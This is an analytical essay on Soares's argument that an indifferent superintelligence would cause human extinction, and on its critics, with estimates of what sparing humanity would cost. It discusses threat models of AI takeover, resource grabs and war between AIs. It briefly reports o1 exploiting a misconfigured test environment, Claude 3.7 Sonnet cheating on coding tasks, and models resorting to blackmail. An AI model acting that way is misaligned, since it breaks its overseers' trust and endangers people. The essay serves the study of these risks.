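# Nate Soares's "But why would the AI kill us?": the argument that an indifferent superintelligence would cause human extinction

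## What the post asks and how it answers

*But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) is a short post by Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The question in the title comes from people who can imagine an AI that outmatches humanity but see no reason for it to attack us if it has nothing against us. Soares answers that an AI with no concern for people would use the Earth and the Sun for its own purposes, and we would die as a side effect because we cannot live without either.

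In the post, Soares defends only the claim that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. He does not argue that a powerful AI would probably be indifferent, or that AIs will ever become that powerful. Most of the post's critics accept the claim he defends, but they doubt that an AI would have no concern for people at all, given how few resources it would need to keep them alive.

### Terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI far better than all of humanity at reaching goals, including through science, engineering and strategy. An AI is *misaligned* if its goals differ from those its developers intended, and *indifferent* if it neither values nor opposes human survival, except as a means to its other goals. A misaligned AI might instead care slightly about people or be hostile to them. An *AI takeover* occurs when misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth and beyond.

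MIRI's case relies heavily on two further ideas, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put in their standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant AI could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals share intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and removing threats, because those help with almost any goal.

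According to the orthogonality thesis, an AI could be highly intelligent and still not value people, but the thesis doesn't establish how likely real AIs are to have any particular goals. Instrumental convergence then yields a prediction about how an AI would behave even if nobody knows its final goals.

### Where the argument comes from

Soares writes that he had been repeating these points aloud and wanted them in one place, and he doesn't claim they are new. He begins by quoting MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else."

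The line goes back at least to a draft chapter by Yudkowsky (2006), dated August 31. He had announced a first draft in June, in an email headed *Two draft papers* (2006). The line was published, slightly reworded, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). There it refers to an AI that has molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and can therefore rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Yudkowsky was already arguing that such an AI would kill us by default, unless it chose among possible rearrangements specifically by how they affect existing things such as people.

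In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still cause harm. In a March 2008 conference talk, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot built to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because it couldn't then play chess. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. More space, time, free energy and matter help with almost all goals, he said, and nothing in such a goal makes the system care whom it hurts in getting them.

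MIRI's 2014 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, turned this into a claim about humans. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) cited Omohundro for the premise that more resources serve nearly all goals, and inferred that a superintelligence would by default have incentives to acquire resources that humanity is now using. They added that such a system would not automatically develop a human sense of fairness or compassion.

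Some people outside this circle also agree with this step. In a 2016 exchange with an economist on the economics site Econlib, the other participant explained it using opportunity cost, the value of what one gives up by using a thing one way rather than another. The participant argued that, to an AI that wants only paperclips, the opportunity cost of a living person is the paperclips it could have made from that person's atoms. The economist replied only "Agree."

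### The dialogue

Soares presents the argument as a dialogue with an imagined skeptic, who first suggests that even an indifferent AI might spare us because it would have no reason to bother killing us.

Soares replies that the biosphere gives the AI a reason, because it is full of usable energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another. Burning it would let the AI do its other work better or faster. He estimates that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight supplies in a day, though he warns that he is working from memory and hasn't redone the calculation for years. Even a small head start is valuable to such an AI because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies permanently out of reach, so probes that leave sooner can reach more of them.

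The doubter points out that Earth has very little energy compared with the rest of the universe, and asks why the AI wouldn't mine asteroids instead. One of Soares's two replies is that the AI will want the Sun. If it builds a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures nearly all the Sun's light, the Earth freezes and everyone on it dies, even if the AI does nothing to them directly.

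One commenter under the post called this "total nonsense" because the solar system lacks the material for a Dyson sphere. Another answered that Mercury, Venus and Mars, spread a metre thick, would cover the Sun's surface about ten times over. The volumes of the three planets actually give a figure of about 190. The same material would make a shell almost three centimetres thick at Mercury's distance from the Sun. There is therefore enough rock, though this doesn't show that anyone could build the sphere. The post's point also doesn't depend on a Dyson sphere. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and the post's most prominent critic, thought it much more plausible that the by-products of very rapid industrialisation would wreck the Earth's climate first.

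The other reply is that the doubter has made the wrong comparison. The Sun holds vastly more energy than the biosphere, which would matter if the AI had to choose between them, but it can take both. An indifferent AI only needs to know whether the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to extract it. A commenter objected that living matter is a one-off store, built up over a long time, and no match for sunlight in the long run. Someone else replied that the AI could burn it and then put solar panels on top. The fact that the gain is small protects people only if the AI has some reason to forgo it, and a wholly indifferent AI would not count anything about people as a reason.

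The doubter still feels that the AI might leave us be "for some reason". Soares says that his answer so far is sufficient, but that the outcome is also "overdetermined", meaning that more than one cause would be enough to produce it. The further cause is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a real competitor to the first even if humanity alone might stand no chance. Soares thinks it would probably be easier for the AI to take people apart than to make everything it builds robust against whatever they come up with next. In a footnote, he argues that surveillance would be harder than killing, because the AI would have to detect and stop every attempt while clever people worked to subvert the monitoring.

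Commenters challenged the argument about human-built rivals more than the one about energy. One argued that a superintelligence builds superintelligences far better than people do, so it should worry about whether the ones it builds will share its goals, and hardly about the ones people build. Another replied that it can have more than one problem at a time. That is fair, but the first commenter's point suggests that a human-built rival is most dangerous to the AI early on, before the AI has pulled far ahead.

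One commenter also objected that the AI could destroy our technology and leave the people alive, since eight billion people without technology would not build a rival any time soon. The commenter conceded that most of them depend on global supply chains and might die anyway. Even so, fear of a rival seems a better reason to destroy human industry than to kill everyone. Christiano and others estimate that guarding people instead would take very few resources.

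After some exchanges about cows, horses and trade, the doubter observes that plenty of horses are still around because people like them. Soares agrees that the same could hold for us if an AI enjoyed having people around more than it enjoyed whatever it could build by taking them apart. But he says nobody knows how to make an AI care about people like this, and as far as he can tell the field is not on track to find out. The doubter then hopes that the AI will care at least a tiny bit. Soares does not argue this point in depth, but says he thinks it is almost as hard to achieve as the whole of alignment and gives the reader some terms to search for.

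### The form of the argument

Soares's arguments about the biosphere and the Sun rest on the same two premises about the AI's motives, that it is indifferent to people and that it has a use for more resources. His other premises are about the world. They are that harvesting yields more resources than it uses, that people cannot prevent it, and that they do not survive it.

Soares had worked on a mathematical version of this years before. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), the universe consists of *n* separate regions, and region *i* is at any time in some state *s*ᵢ. The agent scores the universe as a whole by adding up a score for each region:

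U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ is a constant, so that nothing that happens there changes the total. Take any plan under which the agent gains no resources from the region where people live. Suppose some course of action in that region would use only resources the plan had left idle, replace whatever it used, and produce new resources as well. The authors call this a "cheap lunch" and give building solar panels as an example of an action that replaces what it uses. They prove that the agent can add the cheap lunch to the plan and score just as well, because the human region contributes the same constant either way. If the new resources allow a better result in some other region, the agent does strictly better by taking them.

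They conclude that such agents will not leave humans alone unless the agents' goals place value on the state of the region humans occupy. They were answering, among others, the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would have no need to bother us. The doubter makes the same point about asteroids, and the same reply applies. Abundant resources elsewhere give an agent no reason to pass up a gain here that requires no sacrifice.

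The authors say that the mathematics is not difficult and that readers who already find Omohundro's reasoning obvious will find the theorems trivial. The theorems are still useful because they show that the conclusion depends on Uᵢ being constant. If Uᵢ varies even slightly with whether people are alive, the proof no longer works, and the outcome depends on how the loss in that region compares with the gain elsewhere. The model also treats regions as physically separate, which the authors admit is unrealistic. This simplification understates the danger to people, because in the model nothing the agent does in one region can directly harm another, whereas in reality collectors around the Sun would freeze the Earth even if the AI never visited it.

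The premise about resources also has exceptions. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Such goals are easy to describe but make up a narrow class.

The argument about rivals does not depend on the biosphere being worth harvesting or the Sun being worth enclosing. An AI that had all the energy it could use might still want to be rid of the one species that had shown it could build a competitor. That independence justifies Soares's use of the word "overdetermined". But all of these reasons assume that the AI is indifferent to people. An AI that cared enough about them to forgo the energy might also put up with the trouble of watching them, so a single fact about its motives could defeat all of these reasons.

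### The scope note

Christiano centred his criticism on that fact. He wrote in the comments that sparing people would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would matter more than any incidental effect of gathering resources. He thought Soares should therefore argue about whether an AI would have such a preference, which in his view the post did not address at all.

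Soares replied that this was a different subject, and that he had written the post for the many people he had talked to who were stuck at a more basic point. During the thread he decided he had not been clear enough, and added a sentence near the top saying that he was explaining why an AI "truly indifferent to humanity (and sentient life more generally)" would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. He granted, "with some exasperation" because he had already said so twice, that this does not by itself show that AI will probably kill us all. That conclusion also requires the claim that AI is unlikely to care about us at all, which he believes but does not defend in the post.

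Another commenter was still uneasy about telling people that death is nearly certain if the likelier outcome is that an AI takes the distant galaxies and leaves humanity a small share. The commenter argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with those galaxies, and compared the warning to a climate activist claiming that one missed emissions target will kill everybody. Soares denied misleading anyone. He agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant that it would survive, confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome improbable.

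Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection. He hoped that extinction was not anyone's sticking point, because an AI takeover would be terrible whether or not it killed everybody. On that view, a reader could reject Soares's conclusion and have just as much reason to work on preventing a takeover.

The post's largest unargued assumption is that the AI would be indifferent to humans, but it makes others. Soares assumes the AI has the power to do all this, though one commenter thought it quite possible that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity would fail. He also writes of "the AI", as if there were only one. When one reader said a single ruling AI was unlikely, another replied that several AIs could agree on how to divide the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Soares also assumes that more resources would always help the AI achieve its goals,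 which he mentions only as a brief "if" in the middle of the dialogue.

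## Why MIRI expects an AI to take everything and to have no use for people

Soares's post is the last part of a longer argument. The whole of it appears in MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay for general readers, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. It has five steps:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence.
2. Its goals are not the ones its developers intended.
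3. None of those goals needs living humans.
4. It uses all the resources it can get.
5. Everyone dies.

The post argues for step 5 assuming the other four hold. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. To reach 90%, each of the five steps would need a probability of about 98%, if extinction could come only by this route and each step were equally likely once the earlier ones had happened. The book's title sounds even more certain, but *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, in the book's online supplement, denies that the title expresses complete certainty.

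### What the essay and the book add

For step 1, MIRI argues that nothing will keep AI at the human level. Computers run faster than brains, and developers can make them larger at will. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

The argument for step 2 is that developers grow AIs by training them and do not choose their motives. Training rewards behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. MIRI's main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led to good nutrition until people invented junk food. Soares drew a further lesson from contraception in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast. Before contraception, humans would have reproduced successfully whether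 or not they cared about reproduction as such, so an observer could not have told whether they did. He thinks the helpful behaviour of today's AIs is equally weak evidence about their motives, and that the cases where they go wrong are better evidence.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that this makes the theory impossible to test. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster from future superintelligences but make no checkable predictions about earlier systems. The book's supplement does list misbehaviour by current models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and his co-authors answer that all of this is rare and recognisably human. They also reject the analogy with evolution. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the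 genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison, because a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

They are right that the book's evidence is thin, and the two sides read the same incidents in opposite ways. An AI with human drives could still be dangerous, as people with great power often are. But it would be less likely to be indifferent to people, so whether Soares's conclusion applies to real AIs depends a good deal on which side is right.

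Step 3 is the subject of the book's fifth chapter. The supplement to that chapter, *Its Favorite Things*, mainly claims that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem" and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. The first claim goes beyond the post. If training on users' ratings left an AI wanting approving replies, it would do best with whatever produced them most efficiently, which need not be a person, even though the goal seems to involve people. Similarly, MIRI says that an AI wanting scientific research would build more computers to run copies of itself rather than hire scientists.

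In the essay, MIRI also defends the post's assumption that the AI would have the power to do all this. As a minimum, it imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do, and so do about two hundred years of thinking each week. It concedes that experiments would slow them down. It also describes another way people could die, in which self-copying machines multiply so fast that their waste and heat make the Earth uninhabitable within months. Christiano found a scenario close to this more plausible than a Dyson sphere.

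### Why an AI would want so much

In his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not stop at a few solar panels. His argument starts from how companies train AIs to solve hard problems.

Yudkowsky's example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and read a hidden string of text called a flag, but a bug in the test had kept the program from starting. o1 scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the flag. Yudkowsky says this happened because OpenAI had reinforced chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, which taught the model to notice errors, back up and try another way. He compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which has no passion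 for winning but defends every pawn because that is what a search for winning moves produces. Somebody could build a version that gives pawns away when it is sure to win, but it would not be any simpler.

Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer persistent AIs. Yudkowsky says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. On this view, having many contented AIs would not protect people, because somebody would still build a more driven one.

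The list of incidents that Barnett and colleagues dispute includes regular cheating on coding tasks by a later model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither cheating nor persistence on a task is evidence that a model seeks unlimited resources. o1 used its extra access for a task with a definite end, and a model that cheats on a test may only be trying to pass it.

Yudkowsky has two further arguments that a persistent AI would have an unlimited appetite. The first concerns an AI that stops working as soon as its result is good enough. Its laziness gives it no reason not to build a tireless successor, which may be a perfectly good way to get the job done. The book's supplement makes the same point in *Can we just make it lazy?* and adds that a lazy AI might also rewrite itself to be less lazy. Another page, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, grants that developers could, at great expense,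 penalise an AI for trying too hard, but predicts that the resulting laziness would not survive in a superintelligence.

This argument shows that laziness is an unreliable safeguard, but not that a lazy AI would build the successor. The AI might have many other good-enough options, and it would have a reason to avoid building the successor if it doubted that it could control a mind stronger than its own.

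The second argument is about AIs with many goals. Suppose training leaves an AI with a hundred of them, and the value it places on having an amount *r* of resources is the sum of what each goal gains:

V(*r*) = v₁(*r*) + v₂(*r*) + … + v₁₀₀(*r*)

An AI might have a hundred goals, ninety-nine of which it can fully satisfy with limited resources. If it can always do a little better on the last one by using more energy, Yudkowsky says that is enough for it to want a Dyson sphere. He also expects at least one goal to be open-ended, because goals without limits on space, time and effort are simpler than goals with such limits.

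The arithmetic is right as long as no other goal counts against expansion. But we can only guess whether training would produce an open-ended goal. The more unplanned goals an AI has, the more likely it is that one of them concerns people. Christiano argued similarly in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that preferences form messily, which leaves many ways for an AI to care a little about people.

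### Doubts about instrumental convergence

Some philosophers doubt that the argument's assumptions are enough to show that an AI would seek power. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Dmitri Gallow showed that three constraints on what we assume about an AI's desires leave few goals instrumentally convergent. To predict dangerous power-seeking, one must assume more about what the AI is like and wants. Gallow found that agents with randomly chosen desires tend to prefer options that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more choices open, but he found no such tendency towards acquiring resources. The 2026 paper extends his point, suggesting that much may depend on technical assumptions about how the AI is built.

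In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) makes the question precise by imagining an agent that scores outcomes with a randomly generated utility function and picks the option with the highest expected score, breaking ties at random. Each option leads to a different tree of later decisions. If such an agent is likely to choose one kind of tree over another, reaching that kind of tree is a convergent instrumental goal. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is such a goal, but that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its ultimate goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are the agents MIRI has in mind.

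These results weaken the general argument more than they weaken Soares's post. His argument is conditional on more resources helping the AI reach its goals, which is the kind of substantive assumption Gallow asks for. Whether real AIs would meet that condition depends on how training shapes their goals, and we can't determine that by studying random utility functions.

### If there are several AIs

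The post describes a single AI with the world to itself, and readers objected that there might be many. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, in the book's supplement, treats this as hard to predict but argues that several AIs would be no safer for us. It argues that AIs could respect one another's property, which they might need in order to trade, without respecting ours. An AI that robbed people need not look like a thief to the others, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from a hen. AIs might also inspect one another's minds, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted. Humans could not join such a deal because we could not tell a trustworthy design from a trick.

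That is a good reason to think AIs could leave people out. It is less clear that they would if they gained power gradually, while relying on the same courts as people to protect their money and enforce their contracts. To rob people, they would have to change laws they all relied on, and each AI would have to trust the others to rob only humans. The supplement argues that such laws probably wouldn't last. It predicts that in a city whose laws gave mice all the big decisions and most of the property, the human residents would soon hold nearly all the power. How well the comparison fits depends on whether the AIs are as far ahead of us as we are of mice.

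Christiano thought having several AIs could make things worse. AIs as a whole would gain very little from developing a few days faster, but in a war those days could win one of them a much larger share of everything, so each would have a strong reason to take resources from people. He considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

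### Trade

Even an indifferent AI would keep people alive if it gained more by trading with them than by replacing them. A common retort is that we don't trade with ants. The researcher Katja Grace (2023) argued that this retort rests on a mistake about why we don't, and Soares wrote his post partly in response to her.

Ants could do a lot that we would pay for, such as cleaning pipes, chasing off other insects or leaving the house, and we can't force them to do it. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, costing around $3, and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, probably less than a human cleaner would charge. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. An AI could talk to us, so the reason we don't trade with ants would not apply.

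Grace concedes that AIs may eventually do everything people can do, though not necessarily as soon as they become very powerful. Soares's reply is about that later stage. When his skeptic says that we haven't killed all the cows, Soares answers that one big reason is that we can't yet turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow. He adds that the cow population may collapse once we can grow meat in laboratories. In the same way, an AI would stop trading with you once it could rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that doesn't ask for payment. Even if an AI can communicate with people well enough to trade, trade may not be the best use of the matter and energy that keep a person alive.

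Economists have a well-known reason to expect trade between unequal parties. According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
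| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its advantage is greater in buns. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make 1.5. Both countries gain from trading at any price between those two figures. Yudkowsky uses a price of two buns per hot dog. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Trading saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

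The calculation compares trade with no trade. It leaves out the possibility that Freedonia kills the Sylvanians and takes their land, which Ricardo's law doesn't rule out. Suppose the land and food that support Sylvania's 50 hours of work could support 50 hours of work by Freedonians instead. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, while conquest would gain it 50, minus whatever it lost in the fighting.

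*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's model assumes each party owns itself and can choose to be left alone, so nobody accepts a trade that leaves them worse off than self-sufficiency. If the stronger party can seize what it wants, the weaker one loses that choice. The essay adds that the law does not apply to horses, because they never chose to trade with their owners, so they are not the counterexample that Yudkowsky's wording might suggest. Yudkowsky's other example is the European conquest of the Americas. *Comparative advantage and AI* rejects the claim that colonists hardly traded with Native Americans. If the trade was substantial, the example is more worrying, because the colonists took the land anyway.

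People could also lose out without violence. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee wages a worker can live on. If AIs can put land and energy to more profitable use than growing food, food may cost more than people earn, even if they can still find work.

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article, uses game theory to argue that, by default, humans and AIs each do best by disempowering or destroying the other, even though the conflict would harm both. It proposes giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue, which could make peaceful trade more attractive to them. But this protects people only while an AI expects to gain more from trade than from taking what people have.

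Soares and MIRI both cite horses as an example of animals that stopped being useful to people. The historian Matthew Lowenstein, in *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, found that the early Industrial Revolution increased demand for horses. Railways replaced them over long distances, but the growing economy needed more of them for short trips. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States peaked above 25 million in 1920 and fell to about 3 million by 1970. Southeast AgNet (2026), a farm news service, reports similar figures from the 1954 farm census, which counted about 4.1 million horses and mules and nearly 4.7 million tractors, up from about 246,000 tractors in 1920. Soares mentions only the automobile, but tractors, trucks and better farm roads accounted for much of the decline.

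The fall took fifty years, longer than a horse normally lives, so owners could have caused much of it by breeding fewer animals. An AI in a hurry might not wait that long for people to die out. Horse numbers have since recovered to about ten million, according to *The demographics of the U.S. equine population* (Kilby, 2007), although the United States no longer needs horses for ploughing or haulage. People keep them because they like them. But as Lowenstein points out, that fondness was never strong enough to make people keep setting aside huge areas of land to feed horses they no longer needed.

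## What it would cost an AI to leave people alive

Paul Christiano's comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* is the main challenge to the post. He thought the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people was closer to 50% than 99%, and that Soares had explained badly why it should be 50% rather than 1%. He wanted numbers, and his own guess was that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He pointed out that for humanity today, a trillionth is about $100 a year.

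Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, with everything it could ever obtain worth 1. Let *w* be the value it places on human survival, on the same scale, and let *c* be the share of its resources that it gives up by sparing people. It spares them if *w* > *c*. For an indifferent AI, *w* is zero, so it would not spare people if doing so took any resources at all. But if *c* is a billionth and *w* is a millionth, *w* is a thousand times *c*, and the AI spares them. If *w* is minus a millionth, it would kill people even if it gained no resources by doing so. Christiano argues that *c* is so small that almost any preference for or against human survival would determine whether the AI spares people.

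### The biosphere

Soares estimated, without checking, that the biosphere holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, 450 billion of it in plants, as cited in *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life*. According to Resilience's *The Earth’s Battery Is Running Low*, that much biomass holds 19.2 zettajoules (1.92 × 10²² joules) of chemical energy, or about 35 kilojoules per gram of carbon.

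*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the sunlight above the atmosphere as 1,360 watts per square metre. The average over the whole globe, day and night, is a quarter of that, and the Earth reflects about 30% of that average. This leaves 238 watts per square metre, or about 21 megajoules per square metre per day.

The biosphere holds an average of about 38 megajoules per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is less than two days of sunlight. Nearly all of it is on land, which covers only about 29% of the surface, so the average for land is about 130 megajoules, or a little more than six days. Soares's figure of ten days is therefore too high as an average for land, but by less than a factor of two, and a thick forest would hold more than ten days' worth.

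The energy in the biosphere is still small compared with the Sun's output, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts at 4 × 10²⁶ watts in *The Edges of Our Universe*. At that rate, the Sun takes about 50 microseconds to emit as much energy as the whole biosphere contains.

That comparison only matters to an AI that can already collect most of the Sun's light. For an AI that still relied on industry on Earth, the biosphere would be a much more valuable source of energy, since it holds about thirty times the energy that humanity used in 2022. Even so, Christiano considers the time an AI would gain by burning the biosphere negligible compared with the time it would lose by keeping the Earth habitable.

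### Sunlight

An AI that built a Dyson sphere could leave a gap in it for the Earth. By the time sunlight has travelled a distance *d* from the Sun, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, catches the light that falls on a disc of area π*R*². Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*²

With *R* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or just under half a billionth.

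In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky applies this share to the fortune of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault. Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, so the share came to $77. Yudkowsky writes that Arnault would refuse if you asked him for it.

Yudkowsky was answering people who want to speed up AI development and who argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He says the comparison shows only that being very rich doesn't give anyone a reason to spend even a tiny part of their money on a goal they don't have. It doesn't imply that Arnault has never done any good, and he could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to. Random generosity wouldn't help much either. If Arnault gave his money away at random, $77 at a time, it would run out after about two billion gifts, and there are far more than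 two billion things he could spend it on. Yudkowsky also believes that nobody can make an AI want to spare us, but he says that showing this takes a different and longer argument.

Soares and Christiano roughly agree on what fraction of its resources an AI would give up by leaving people alive, since half a billionth is within Christiano's range. They disagree about whether an AI would want to give up any resources for this.

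Keeping people alive could also take a much smaller share of the AI's energy. Half a billionth is a share of one star's output, and an AI that spread through space would have many stars. It could also keep people somewhere other than on a sunlit Earth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive. That is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, though growing people's food would take far more. But leaving a gap for sunlight would not work if the AI took the Sun apart, which *On Eating the Sun* predicts because the Sun is by far the largest nearby supply of material for computers. The AI would then have to light the Earth itself.

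### Heat and delay

Christiano thinks an AI's industry would ruin the Earth's climate before the AI built a Dyson sphere. One reason to agree is that a Dyson sphere would come late in the AI's expansion. The AI might clean up its chemical pollution, but it could not avoid producing heat, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, whatever its source.

Balbi and Lingam estimate how much an Earth-like planet can take. If *T* is the planet's average temperature, *Q* the waste heat per square metre, *S* the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere and *A* the fraction of it that the planet reflects, the warming is

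Δ*T* / *T* = (1 + 4*Q* / (1 − *A*)*S*)^¼ − 1

Today *Q* is about 0.04 watts per square metre, negligible next to the greenhouse effect. The table applies their equation to three levels of warming they discuss, starting from today's energy use. Two per cent is roughly the average growth rate since the Industrial Revolution.

| Warming | Likely effect | Waste heat compared with today | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if energy use doubles every year |
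|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 °C | Biodiversity collapses | 500 times | 315 years | 9 years |
| 12 °C | Much of the Earth is too hot for humans and most other mammals | 1,050 times | 350 years | 10 years |
| 42 °C | The Earth starts to lose its water | 4,300 times | 420 years | 12 years |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that waste heat makes a planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years if its energy use grows by about 1% a year. An AI's energy use could grow much faster, but it would have to double about once a month for waste heat alone to make the Earth uninhabitable within months, as in MIRI's scenario.

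Solar power collected on the ground adds less heat, because most of that light would have warmed the Earth anyway. But covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would still warm it by about 27 °C and block the sunlight for everyone underneath.

This makes Christiano's ordering plausible. Doubling energy use nine or ten times is far easier than enclosing a star, and an AI that wanted to enclose a star would probably do so along the way. It could spare people by moving its industry into space before the Earth got too hot, but that would slow it down. Christiano guesses the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He thinks MIRI's assumptions would imply a delay of hours or days, which he finds implausible.

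Ord estimates that a civilisation leaving Earth now at close to the speed of light could reach about 20 billion galaxies, and that about three of them become unreachable each year. The reachable region shrinks by roughly one part in five billion a year, so a month's delay would lose about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ (seventeen trillionths) of it, which is again within Christiano's range. The same share of humanity's income would be about $1,700 a year.

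Ord estimates that the reachable region contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so a month's delay would put between 17 billion and 1.7 trillion of them out of reach. Freethink's *94% of the universe’s galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* gives a figure slightly below that range, about 160 billion stars a year, or 13 billion a month.

An AI deciding whether to wait would weigh the loss against its other goals, so the fraction of stars lost matters more than the number. Ord reasons the same way about human expansion, saying that a year's delay would be worth it if it made spacecraft faster, or success more likely, by even one part in five billion. An indifferent AI might therefore wait years to improve its probes, but it wouldn't wait any longer for our sake.

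### Guarding people

In response to Soares's point about human-built rivals, a commenter under the post argued that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, using not much more energy than the humans' own bodies do. The guards would be more copies of the machines that already protected everything else the AI owned. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

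The arithmetic supports the claim that sparing people would take few resources, if the AI is strong. Suppose that guarding each person takes a kilowatt, ten times what the person's body uses. Guarding eight billion people would then take 8 trillion watts, or about a fiftieth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. Killing people may well be easier than guarding them, as Soares says, but guarding them would take so little energy that the difference would hardly matter to an AI with any wish to keep them.

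The same guards would be a heavy burden for an AI that has only just taken over, because eight trillion watts is about 40% of all the power humanity now uses. Such an AI could save energy by watching only the people and factories capable of building a rival, but that would be riskier, and it would have fewer resources to spare.

### When sparing people would cost more

Christiano thought an AI might care nothing for people and kill them as a side effect of taking resources. But he considered three other causes of mass death more likely, and in each, something outweighs the small loss, worked out above, that an AI would take by sparing people.

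He thinks the most likely of these is war between AIs. If all the AIs wait a day, together they lose only about half a trillionth of what they could reach. But if a day's lead would win one of them an extra tenth of everything, that day is worth nearly 200 billion times as much to it. A preference strong enough to protect people in peacetime could easily be too weak in a war. *On Eating the Sun* similarly suggests that AIs acting together might avoid using up energy in ways that are hard to reverse, whereas competing AIs would have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines quickly. The essay predicts that the Sun will be dismantled in either case.

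People could also die because an AI was too weak to take over without killing them. It might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or it might be unable to ensure that they were harmless while alive. This explains billions of deaths better than it explains extinction, since a threat is only useful if it leaves somebody alive to give in.

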